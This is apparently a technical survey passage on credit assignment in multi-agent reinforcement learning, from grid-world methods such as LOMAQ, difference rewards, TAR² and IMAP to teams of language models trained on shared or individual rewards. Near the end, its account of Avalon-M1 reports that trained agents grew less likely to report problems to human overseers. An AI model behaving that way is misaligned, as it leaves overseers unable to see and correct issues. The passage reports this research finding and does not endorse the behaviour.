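QMIX has one mixing network, which combines the agents' values for their own actions (their *utilities*) into a team value. LOMAQ, a newer method, divides the agents into groups and gives each group its own mixing network, which learns to predict the group's future reward from that group's rewards. With a single group, LOMAQ is essentially QMIX. With one agent per group, each network learns from one agent's local reward.

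Agent i's utility feeds into its neighbours' predictions as well as its own, so training also adjusts agent i's choices when a neighbour's reward rises or falls. This stops the agents from becoming selfish. The method keeps the useful cross terms between neighbours and leaves out those between agents too far apart to matter.

In every mixing network, raising an agent's utility must never lower any group's predicted value. Zohar and colleagues prove that if the true values can satisfy this condition, the team does best when each agent picks the action that maximizes its own utility.

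They also prove a bound on the reward lost while learning a one-step problem. For a learner that treats each joint action separately, the bound grows with the square root of the number of joint actions. For a learner with one group per agent, it grows with the square root of the total number of individual actions. With 15 agents and five actions each, there are about 30 billion joint actions and 75 individual actions.

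The rule fails when agents compete. If two agents race for the same food and agent 1 takes it, agent 1's value rises and agent 2's falls. If the agents are in separate groups, no mixing network that obeys the rule can represent this. If they are in the same group, the group's total stays the same whoever takes the food, so the problem disappears. Zohar and colleagues prove that merging groups never breaks the rule. Designers should therefore put agents that compete for the same rewards in the same group, although this adds noise within the group.

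The LOMAQ tests used 15 agents that either balanced poles on carts joined by springs or covered landmarks within fixed regions. LOMAQ beat every other method on both tasks. Independent Q-learners with local rewards learned quickly but settled on a worse solution, and methods with a global reward learned slowly. Agents earned rewards at almost every step, so the tests show how local rewards affect a large team but not whether LOMAQ can find a rare reward. LOMAQ also needs a fixed map of which agents are neighbours, so it suits carts on springs better than robots that roam a warehouse.

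### Crediting an agent only for what it could have affected

When agents move around, the teammates each one can influence change from step to step. Le and Ta's method accounts for this by crediting agent j with agent i's rewards only from the first step at which j's action could have affected i. It drops the other cross terms.

1. At each step, note which agents can affect agent i's next state. These links form a *dependence graph*.
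2. Follow the links forward in time from agent j's action. Influence can pass through other agents, so j can affect i by way of a third agent.
3. Find the first step at which such a chain reaches agent i.
4. Multiply agent j's score by agent i's rewards from that step onwards, and ignore agent i's earlier rewards.
5. Do this for every teammate, and add agent j's own rewards in full.

Suppose robot 1 turns left at step 100. It passes close to robot 3 at step 110, and robot 3 passes close to robot 2 at step 120. Robot 2 delivers one shelf at step 105 and another at step 130. Local rewards give the turn no credit for either delivery, a global reward gives it credit for both, and the dependence graph gives it credit only for the second.

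Le and Ta prove that leaving out the earlier rewards doesn't change the average gradient, so the agents still maximise the team return, with less noisy gradient estimates. The proof assumes that each agent's own state reveals which teammates can affect that agent. This condition fails when an unseen teammate moves into an agent's view, and Le and Ta acknowledge that real tasks rarely satisfy it exactly.

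After a robot first contacts a teammate, the method credits the robot with all of the teammate's later rewards, whether or not they are relevant. On a small map, where any two robots soon meet, this works much like a global reward. The sample-complexity theorem therefore guarantees little reduction in the number of samples needed there.

#### Learning the graph

The dependence graph is usually unknown, so Le and Ta estimate it. They train two networks to predict agent j's action, one from agent j's state alone and the other from agent j's state plus agent i's state and next state. If j's action affected i, then i's next state gives information about that action, so the second network predicts it more accurately.

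The algorithm draws a link from j to i when the uncertainty left in the second guess is less than c times the uncertainty in the first, with c = 0.9 in all the experiments. An agent that picks among six actions at random has an uncertainty of 2.58 bits, so the link appears when agent i's movements reduce this uncertainty below 2.33 bits. Setting c to 0 removes every link between agents and leaves plain local rewards.

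The estimate measures the effects of an agent's actions but not of its position, so it can miss a robot that blocks a teammate by parking in a corridor and doing nothing. It can also produce false links between agents that merely see each other, since one agent can observe what another did without being affected by it. Le and Ta reduce this second problem with an extra network that filters out information irrelevant to the observing agent.

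An approximate graph biases the gradient. The bound on this bias is proportional to the error in the graph's model of the environment, multiplied by γ/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 that factor is 9,900, so the bound guarantees little unless the model is almost perfect.

The theory drops a teammate's rewards before first contact, but the version used in the experiments multiplies them by 1 − λ, where λ = 0.95 is a setting of the learner. Those rewards keep 5% of their weight, so an agent still gets a little credit if the graph misses a link.

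#### Results with the dependence graph

Over the six LBF tasks, a learned graph scored 0.89 with IPPO and 0.85 with MAPPO, while the better of the plain local and global rewards scored 0.68 with IPPO and 0.77 with MAPPO. The graph stayed competitive both on the standard tasks, where local rewards do well, and on the winner-takes-all tasks, where local rewards mostly fail.

Le and Ta also compared the learned graph with a hand-made one, which linked each agent to at most the two closest agents within two cells. MAPPO did almost as well with the learned graph as with the hand-made one, so a simple distance rule may be enough in a foraging task.

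In the navigation task with added noise, where the graph was known in advance, the method outperformed the global reward by a wider margin as the team grew.

In SMAClite, the method brought no clear gain over the better of the two plain rewards. It matched the global reward in the battle of 25 marines against 30, where local rewards did worse, and matched local rewards on the corridor map, where the global reward did worse. But the designer did not have to choose between them in advance, which is useful when nobody knows whether selfish behavior helps in an environment.

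### Difference rewards

Many tasks supply only a global reward. If the designer can recompute that reward for actions the agents didn't take, *difference rewards* can recover each agent's contribution. An agent's difference reward is the team's reward minus what the team would have earned, on average, if that agent had chosen its action afresh from its own policy while everyone else acted as they did. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, write it as

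D_i = R(s, a) − Σ_b π_i(b | s) × R(s, a with agent i's action replaced by b)

where s is the state, a is the joint action and the sum runs over agent i's possible actions b.

In the foraging example, A (level 1) and B (level 2) load the level-3 food together while C is elsewhere, and the team earns 1/2. Suppose each agent picks "load" with probability 1/6. If A had chosen again while B still loaded, the team would have earned 1/2 with probability 1/6 and nothing otherwise, an average of 1/12. A's difference reward is therefore 1/2 − 1/12 = 5/12, and B's is the same. C's action could not have changed the result, so C gets 1/2 − 1/2 = 0.

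Difference rewards can also help agents learn from near misses. If B tries to load the food while A stands still beside it, the team gets no reward. A's difference reward is 0 − 1/12 = −1/12, because the team would have been rewarded if A had loaded too. An ordinary reward, local or global, would be 0 for both agents. Learning from near misses is useful in sparse tasks, where they are more common than successes.

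Difference rewards fail to credit agents when more of them help than the task needs. If C (level 2) joins A and B, any two of the three could load the food. Replacing any one agent's action therefore leaves the team's reward at 1/2, so all three agents get 0.

Castellini and colleagues replace the return at each step with the sum of the difference rewards from that step onwards. They state that this is the same as subtracting an unbiased baseline, which would leave the average gradient unchanged. That is true for a one-step task, but over several steps the quantity subtracted depends on later states, which the agent's earlier actions influenced.

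Suppose an agent moves onto a square where the team will earn a reward of 1 on the next step whatever the agent does. The difference reward on that next step is 1 − 1 = 0, so the move that earned the team its reward gets no credit. This could matter a great deal in a warehouse, where almost all the work is getting into position.

When the designer can't recompute the reward, Castellini and colleagues train a network to predict it from the state and the joint action, and use its predictions for actions the agents didn't take. They tested both versions on two tasks with three and eight agents, using ten seeds.

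In a task where agents spread out over landmarks, the version with the true reward learned good policies with both three and eight agents. The version with the learned reward did well with three agents but struggled with eight, as did COMA, an older method that makes the same kind of subtraction with a learned action value. In a pursuit task, the version with the learned reward did nearly as well as the one with the true reward, even with eight agents, while COMA did badly.

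A reward network is hard to learn when rewards are sparse, because nearly every reward it trains on is 0. It can be accurate on almost every example by always predicting 0, which makes every difference reward 0 until the first successes. A designer with a simulator can avoid the network by copying the environment and replaying the step with a different action, as Mahjoub and colleagues did to measure each agent's contribution.

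### Learning per-agent rewards from a final outcome

In the hardest case, the team gets a single reward at the end of the episode, such as one for winning or losing. Difference rewards don't help before the last step, because the reward until then is 0 whatever the agents do. Several methods instead train a model to divide the final reward among steps and agents, then train the agents on the model's rewards.

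LOMAQ includes a simple method for splitting the global reward into local rewards in tasks with a reward at every step. One network per agent predicts a local reward from that agent's own state and action, and training makes the predictions add up to the global reward. In the 15-agent tests, this method reached the same policy as training with true local rewards, after a short delay.

Splitting a global reward into local rewards fails when the reward depends on several agents at once. When two agents stood on a landmark with a reward of 1, the model assigned each agent a reward of 1 and predicted a total of 2. Adding a term for pairs of agents corrected the total but moved all the reward into that term, leaving neither agent with a local reward. A small penalty on the pair term gave a usable split.

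#### TAR²

Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR²*, divide the final reward twice, giving agent i at step t

r_i,t = (agent i's share of step t) × (step t's share of the episode) × (final reward)

The steps' shares of the reward add up to 1, and so do the agents' shares within each step. If a battle ends with a reward of 10 and the model gives step 7 a fifth of the credit and agent A half of that, then A receives 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1 for step 7.

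A neural network computes the shares of the final reward from each agent's observations and actions and from how the episode ended. It trains on past episodes, learning to predict rewards that add up to the real final reward and to predict each agent's action.

Kapoor and colleagues claim that the new rewards in TAR² leave the best policies unchanged and that the gradient points in the same direction as before. The first claim rests on *potential-based shaping*, a standard way to add bonuses without changing the best policy. Such bonuses cancel out over an episode, so no behaviour can collect more of them than another. The rewards in TAR² don't cancel, because they are designed to add up to the final reward.

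How the team reward is split can therefore change what an agent prefers. Suppose one way of playing earns the team 10 and gives agent A a 30% share, while another earns 8 and gives A 50%. A receives 3 from the first and 4 from the second, which means that if it maximises its own learned rewards, it will choose the second, even though that is worse for the team. So learned local rewards need the same alignment test as hand-written ones.

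On three SMAClite battles and three football scenarios, with all rewards held back until the end of the episode, TAR² beat four other ways of dividing the final reward. Agents trained with one of these, an even split across all agents and steps, stopped improving early. In football, agents trained with TAR² also matched or beat those that received dense rewards at every step. Results became unstable when the shares did not have to add up to the true reward.

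#### IMAP

IMAP, the method in *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025, revised 2026), learns from pairs of finished episodes in which one had a better outcome than the other. It trains a model to give the better episode a higher total score. If the model scores the better episode 2 and the other 1, it assigns a probability of about 73% to the correct ranking, and training pushes this towards 100%.

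The total score is a sum over steps and a weighted sum over agents, with weights that add up to 1. Each agent therefore has its own learned reward at every step. A centralised critic trains on the weighted sum, and each agent's policy trains on that agent's part.

IMAP makes much better use of rare successes but doesn't produce them. It discards pairs of episodes with equal outcomes because the model can't learn from them. If the team loses every battle at the start of training, IMAP can't begin to learn until an episode ends differently.

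Bui and colleagues prove a bound on how far the agents' separate updates can differ from the gradient of the learned team score. The error is zero when each agent's learned values are consistent with its current policy, and it grows the more the mismatch varies across situations. The bound does not limit how far the learned score can be from the real outcome. It also assumes complete returns, whereas the experiments used the usual shortened version with λ = 0.95.

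A second theorem concerns how much credit a final outcome can give each agent in tasks where each agent makes one yes-or-no decision and success needs some group of at most k agents to say yes. The credit it guarantees depends on k and on how often agents say yes, but not on the size of the team. If agents say yes one time in six, going from k = 2 to k = 3 cuts the guaranteed credit to about a quarter, even when the team succeeds equally often. This is another reason joint tasks are much harder than their team size suggests.

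The table shows win rates after 10 million steps in four of the nine battles from SMACv2, a newer version of the StarCraft challenge. The only rewards were +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second column of results comes from a simpler model that learns one dense team reward from the same comparisons. The last two columns use IMAP's model, first with the same credit for every agent and then with separate credit for each.

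| Battle | Final outcome only (MAPPO) | Simpler team reward | IMAP, shared credit | IMAP, per-agent credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 0.0% | 27.0% | 43.5% | 44.0% |
| Terran, 5 against 5 | 32.0% | 38.1% | 45.3% | 46.8% |
| Zerg, 5 against 5 | 18.5% | 25.8% | 38.5% | 42.1% |
| Zerg, 10 against 11 | 4.6% | 8.7% | 14.4% | 17.2% |

Most of the gain comes from spreading the outcome over time. Dividing it among the agents added between 0.5 and 3.7 percentage points, which is less than the variation between seeds in many of the battles. But it helped in all nine battles, which would happen by chance about once in 500 times, so the effect is probably real but small.

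Per-agent credit mattered more in simulated robots where each agent controls some of the joints. The average return rose from 296 to 361 on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and from −317 to −182 on Reacher, a robot arm. Each configuration collected its own training data, so these comparisons don't perfectly isolate the effect of per-agent credit.

The final outcome doesn't determine how credit is split among the agents. In a small relay task with two agents, Bui and colleagues changed the agents' separate parts of the model without changing the team's learned reward, and the agents' updates still changed. A model can therefore predict outcomes well and still give credit to the wrong agent.

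In a comparison on three SMAClite battles, IMAP had the highest average on two and TAR² on the third, so neither is a clear first choice.

### What to try

The table shows which of the methods above suit what a designer has available. A fair evaluation of any of these methods compares its team return with that of the same learner trained on plain local rewards and on plain global rewards.

| What you have | What to try | What can go wrong |
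|---|---|---|
| Local rewards that add up to the team's reward | A blend with τ around 0.5 to 0.7, rising towards 1 | Agents learn selfish habits before τ rises; the right τ changes with team size |
| Two separate goals, one for the team and one for each agent | One critic for each reward (DE-MADDPG) | The scale of the rewards silently decides which goal wins |
| A sparse team reward and dense bonuses of doubtful quality | Two policies per agent (IRAT) | The bonuses never lead the team to a success, so the team policy has nothing to learn from |
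| Local rewards, a value-based learner and fixed neighbours | Group mixing networks (LOMAQ) | Agents in different groups compete for the same reward |
| Local rewards on a large map where agents seldom meet | The dependence graph, starting with a simple distance rule | The graph misses agents that block others by standing still; small maps give little saving |
| A global reward that you can recompute for other actions | Difference rewards | Agents get no credit for getting into position, or when more agents help than necessary |
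| One outcome at the end of the episode | A learned split (TAR² or IMAP) | Every early episode ends the same way; the model credits the wrong agent |

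## Training teams of language models on one final outcome

Teams of language models usually get one reward at the end of an episode. Several agents, often copies of one network, exchange messages while they work on a maths problem or a program, and a checker then marks the final answer right or wrong. Each action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word), so a team may take tens of thousands of actions before it receives a reward. The designer has to choose between giving that reward to every agent and rewarding each agent for its own part.

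Most of these methods have no critic. Instead, they run several attempts at the same problem and compare them, as in group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). An attempt with reward R gets the advantage

A = (R − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in an attempt uses the same advantage, which replaces the δ of an actor-critic method. If two of eight attempts earn 1 and the other six earn 0, the successful attempts have an advantage of +1.73 and the failed ones −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is 0 and the algorithm learns nothing from that problem.

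### Rewarding the team's best answer

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, trained teams of four copies of a small model. The agents had no assigned roles and could message each other whenever they chose. All four received the same reward:

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the team's token allowance used)

S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. A team that succeeds using half its token allowance gets a reward of 0.875. Failed teams get no penalty for token use, because a penalty would give a failing team a higher reward for giving up early.

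In the foraging and warehouse tasks, the global reward was the sum or mean of the agents' rewards. Jha and colleagues rejected the sum because it would give larger teams more reward for the same success. They rejected the mean because it would reward each agent for its own correct answer, which would encourage agents to solve the problem separately and then argue towards a consensus.

Suppose three agents pass on what they know and the fourth gives the right answer. The team's best outcome is 1, but the mean is 1/4. To raise the mean to 1, the other three would have to use tokens repeating the answer. This argument for rewarding the best outcome makes sense when the user needs only one right answer, but Jha and colleagues didn't train any teams on the sum or the mean, so the size of the effect is unknown.

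### Individual rewards in the same teams

Jha and colleagues tested individual rewards on two tasks. In the first, each agent holds a private number and the team must return all the numbers in order. In the second, each agent explores its own copy of the same maze, and the team succeeds when any agent finds the exit. The table gives success rates on new problems after training.

| Training | Private numbers | Maze |
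|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 93% | 90% |
| Individual reward | 13% | 91% |
| Shared reward, no messages | not possible | 70% |
| Imitating successful teams | 35% | not run |
| Four agents trained alone, best answer counts | not possible | 80% |

In the numbers task, an agent's own number helps only its teammates, so an agent with an individual reward gains nothing by sending it. Late in training with individual rewards, agents that never sent their number were right more often than agents that did (5.6% against 1.8%), but their teams succeeded about 6 percentage points less often. The share of agents that read their messages before sending anything rose to 48% with individual rewards and fell to 0.4% with the shared reward, under which most teams settled on one broadcast per agent.

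This is the same problem as in the Forced Coordination kitchen, where the supplier stopped passing onions. The language models also shared all their weights, which didn't help.

The maze result is weaker evidence that individual rewards are safe. Before the reinforcement learning, Jha and colleagues trained these agents to imitate scripted explorers that told each other which branches they had searched. After this imitation training, the teams already solved 85% of mazes. The experiment therefore tested whether 200 updates with individual rewards would destroy the habit of sharing this information, not whether individual rewards could create it.

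Jha and colleagues trained each condition only once. They used six random seeds for evaluation, so the error bars don't include variation between training runs. The 80-point gap in the numbers task is probably too large to be explained by that variation, but smaller gaps could be.

### Larger teams at test time

Jha and colleagues trained with four agents and then tested the same networks in teams of up to 16. In the numbers task, each additional agent adds another number that the agents have to send, read and record. If each transfer succeeds with probability 0.9, a given agent collects all three other numbers 73% of the time in a team of four, but all 15 only 21% of the time in a team of 16.

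The shared-reward teams led the individual-reward teams by 81 percentage points with four agents, 85 with six, 55 with eight and 18 with twelve. Every method performed poorly with 16 agents.

Extra agents help in the maze even if they never communicate, since any one of them may find the exit. The trained team beat the same number of solo-trained agents by 9 points with four agents and by 7 with six, but only the six-agent gap remained significant after correction for multiple tests. With eight or more agents, the two groups performed about equally.

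These tests changed the team size only after training, so they don't measure how much harder a larger team is to train. Jha and colleagues note that a shared reward should become noisier for each agent as the team grows, but they didn't train larger teams to test this.

### One reward for a whole organisation

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model, with 120 billion parameters, to work as an organisation. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, all running on the same weights. The agents share files and a message board, and work under a time limit that rose from two hours to just over five during training.

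Rewards in this system come from the agents' tool calls, so different agents can receive different amounts. Zarov and colleagues add up the whole organisation's rewards, compare the total with those from other attempts at the same task, and apply the resulting advantage to every token of every agent. This is a global reward in the usual sense. They could have trained each agent on its own rewards, but didn't test that.

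The reward also included a penalty when an organisation hired fewer specialists than its budget allowed, which gave the agents a reason to hire that was separate from doing the task well.

Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. Zarov and colleagues then compared the trained organisation with the same trained model working alone, alone with as many tokens as the organisation, and as eight separate agents with a selector that picks one answer.

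| Benchmark | One agent | Organisation of up to eight hires | One agent, same tokens | Eight separate agents and a selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs (IMO-ProofBench-Advanced) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Searching for facts (BrowseComp-Internal) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

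Most of the organisation's gain came from using more tokens. On the benchmarks where it beat one agent, a single agent given the same number of tokens recovered about four fifths of the gain. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, the organisation led the eight separate agents by less than a point. It had a clearer advantage in speed, finishing about three times as fast as the single agent with the same tokens and nearly twice as fast as the separate agents.

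The organisation also beat Nemotron 3 Super, which Nvidia trained from the same base model, on every benchmark when each model used its best set-up. But the models differ in their training data and much else, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the reward. Zarov and colleagues had too little computing power to train a single agent on the same tasks for comparison. Their results show that a global reward was enough to train an organisation of up to nine agents, but not that it was better than local rewards.

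Noise made training harder for Zarov and colleagues, who name long episodes, many agents and many kinds of task as sources of variance. They raised the batch from 200 groups of attempts to 900 during training. Other developers avoid the problem by training fewer agents. Kimi K2.5's developers, for example, train only the agent that assigns the work and freeze the rest.

Rewarding a team for its results can also have side effects outside the task. In safety tests, Zarov and colleagues' agents almost always refused to take harmful actions, but in two of three scenarios they became less likely to report problems to human overseers as training went on. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because nothing in training rewarded such reports, though their experiments don't isolate the cause.

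### From consensus to individual correctness

Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, appear at first to compare global and local rewards directly. Four small models answer a multiple-choice science question in turn, and each sees the earlier answers. The team reward is

r = α × (share of agents that are right) + (1 − α) × (consensus reward)

The consensus reward is the share of agents that give the most common answer if that answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong. Setting α to 0 rewards only correct consensus, and setting it to 1 rewards only individual correctness.

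However, every agent receives r whatever the value of α, so even "individual correctness" is a global reward. It also equals consensus when the right answer is the most common one. For example, if three of four agents choose the right answer, both are 3/4. If only one is right and the other three agree on a wrong answer, individual correctness is 1/4 and consensus is 0. Lowering α therefore makes the global reward sparser by removing some of the partial credit.

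The experiment compares two ways of using the global reward. MA-GRPO gives every agent the team's advantage. COSAC fits a simple model that predicts the team's reward from each agent's answer, then credits each agent with the difference in predicted reward between its actual answer and the answers it might have given, much as difference rewards do. COSAC also samples how the later agents might have responded, which requires no extra reward checks.

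In one attempt, the four agents answered A, D, D and A, and the correct answer was A. MA-GRPO gave every agent an advantage of −0.016. COSAC gave them +0.040, −0.109, −0.109 and +0.138, so only the two correct agents got positive advantages.

The table gives the average reward over training and, after the slash, the reward at the end.

| Weight on individual correctness (α) | MA-GRPO | COSAC |
|---|---|---|
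| 0 | 0.663 / 0.838 | 0.721 / 0.910 |
| 0.5 | 0.689 / 0.897 | 0.747 / 0.925 |
| 1 | 0.738 / 0.922 | 0.757 / 0.903 |

COSAC learned faster at every α. At α = 0 and α = 0.5, its average was 0.058 higher, at least twice the standard error of either method's average. At α = 1, where the reward gives the most partial credit, the lead was only 0.019, less than COSAC's standard error of 0.023, so it could be due to chance. Scores in different rows aren't comparable because each row uses a different reward. Each run trained a team on a single question, chosen because the agents disagreed on it at first, so the results measure how fast a team learns one answer.

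Deshmukh and colleagues also tested a coding team of a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser, rewarded only for the final program. COSAC averaged 0.948 over training, compared with 0.867 for MA-GRPO, but 81% of the gain came from one of the ten tasks. COSAC also used a learning rate four times as high to make up for its smaller advantages.

*The Trace Is the State* (2026) estimates the same kind of credit by rerunning the team from a recorded decision with a different action. This is easier with text than with robots because the record contains everything the agent saw, but each rerun needs another reward check. When Deshmukh and colleagues gave this method roughly the same number of checks as the others, it learned more slowly than MA-GRPO at every α. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses estimates that take less computation and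 depend on how the team is organised, to try to stop agents from free-riding on a joint reward.

### Rewarding only the agent whose answer counts

*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) has the clearest comparison of shared and local rewards. Several agents answer a school maths problem, a router picks one answer, and only that answer is graded. The shared reward goes to all the agents, while the winner-takes-all reward goes only to the agent whose answer the router picked.

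Winner-takes-all rewards can be misaligned in the same way as rewards that encourage stealing kills. Suppose two agents are both right and the router picks the first 80% of the time. The first agent earns 0.8 on average, although the team would have scored just as well without it. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that the bias in an agent's gradient comes entirely from the reward it takes from its competitors.

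With three agents, training showed no clear difference between the shared reward and two signals that estimate each agent's contribution. Ben-Gal and Tong then trained teams of nine with a router that picked at random. An agent can't influence a random router, so the winner-takes-all reward became aligned with the team's goal. These are the average gains in test accuracy, in percentage points:

| Learning rate | Shared reward | Winner takes all | Estimated contribution |
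|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +4.6 |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 | +6.5 | +4.9 |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 | +2.4 | +8.3 |

At the highest of these rates, four of the ten agents trained on the shared reward collapsed, ending more than 5 points below where they started. One winner-takes-all agent also collapsed, but none of those trained on estimated contributions did. Estimated contributions beat the shared reward in 24 of 30 paired comparisons. They also beat winner-takes-all in 21 of 30, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

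### Separate rewards for separate roles

When agents have different jobs, the designer can check each job separately. *MarsRL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) trains a solver, a verifier that looks for mistakes and a corrector. Under a shared reward, a verifier that wrongly rejects a correct solution still gets credit if the corrector's version is also correct. *MarsRL* instead rewards the solver and corrector for matching the reference answer, and the verifier for judging the solution correctly. Training raised the full system's score on the 2025 AIME, a competition maths exam, from 85.6% to 93.3%, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the separate rewards rather than from training in general.

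Two other studies train teams whose members each hold part of the information. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) gives separate rewards for sharing facts, asking for them and answering privately. *TeamGym* (2026) rewards only the team's final decision, but its agents still learned when to take part and whom to let speak.

### How the experiments compare

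| Study | Reward | Weights | Did it test the alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | Global: the team's best outcome | Shared | Yes, individual rewards on two tasks |
| Zarov and colleagues | Global: the sum of all rewards | Shared | No |
| Deshmukh and colleagues | Global at every α | A separate adapter (a small set of extra weights) for each agent | Only estimated credit, no local rewards |
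| Ben-Gal and Tong | Shared, or only for the agent the router picks | A separate adapter for each agent | Yes, with nine agents |

The results agree with the grid-world experiments in two ways. Individual rewards fail when the team needs work that earns no reward for the agent doing it, as in the numbers task. When the local reward is aligned, the disadvantage of a shared reward grows with team size. With three agents, the variance of one agent's updates before training was 0.41 times as large under an estimated-contribution signal as under the shared reward. The ratio was 0.15 with six agents and 0.09 with nine. Deshmukh and colleagues found the same trend in a simple game without language models, where the shared advantage did slightly better than COSAC with two agents and worse with ten.

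### Sparse rewards for a pretrained model

A robot that starts with a random network has to find its first reward by accident, but a pretrained language model can already read, write and reason, so it often succeeds before any reinforcement learning. Ben-Gal and Tong's agents solved 51–61% of the maths problems before it. The shared reward was hard for them to learn from because it was noisy, since a reward of 0 or 1 varies most when success is about as likely as failure.

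A few early successes can be enough for a team to learn. In the numbers task, untrained teams succeeded in about 1.6% of attempts, roughly as often as four random robots make a delivery in an episode in the small warehouse. Each update used 256 attempts, so the first update included about four successes. The model could already send messages and sort numbers, and its instructions included an example message. In most failed teams, at least one agent hadn't sent its number, so training had to make agents send messages more often. The success rate reached 93% within 200 updates.

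The maze was harder. Without the scripted examples, teams started at 2.6% and reached only 13.5% with the shared reward. With the examples, they started at 85%, and reinforcement learning added about 5 points. The examples, which showed the model how to explore, helped far more on this sparse task than the reward did. The study that rewards agents for sharing and asking for facts also adds a few demonstrations, because its model rarely asks useful questions early in training.

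Zarov and colleagues made rewards less sparse by choosing tasks scored on partial progress, such as the share of software tests passed. An organisation that runs out of time still receives some reward.

Credit assignment over time is harder for language models than for robots. A team of four in the maze can generate almost 33,000 tokens, and every token gets the same advantage. An organisation in Zarov and colleagues' system can generate millions. With individual rewards, fewer agents would share the credit for a success, but it would still be spread over every token an agent wrote. Jha and colleagues didn't train a team with individual rewards in the maze without the scripted examples, which would have been the closest match to a sparse grid-world task.
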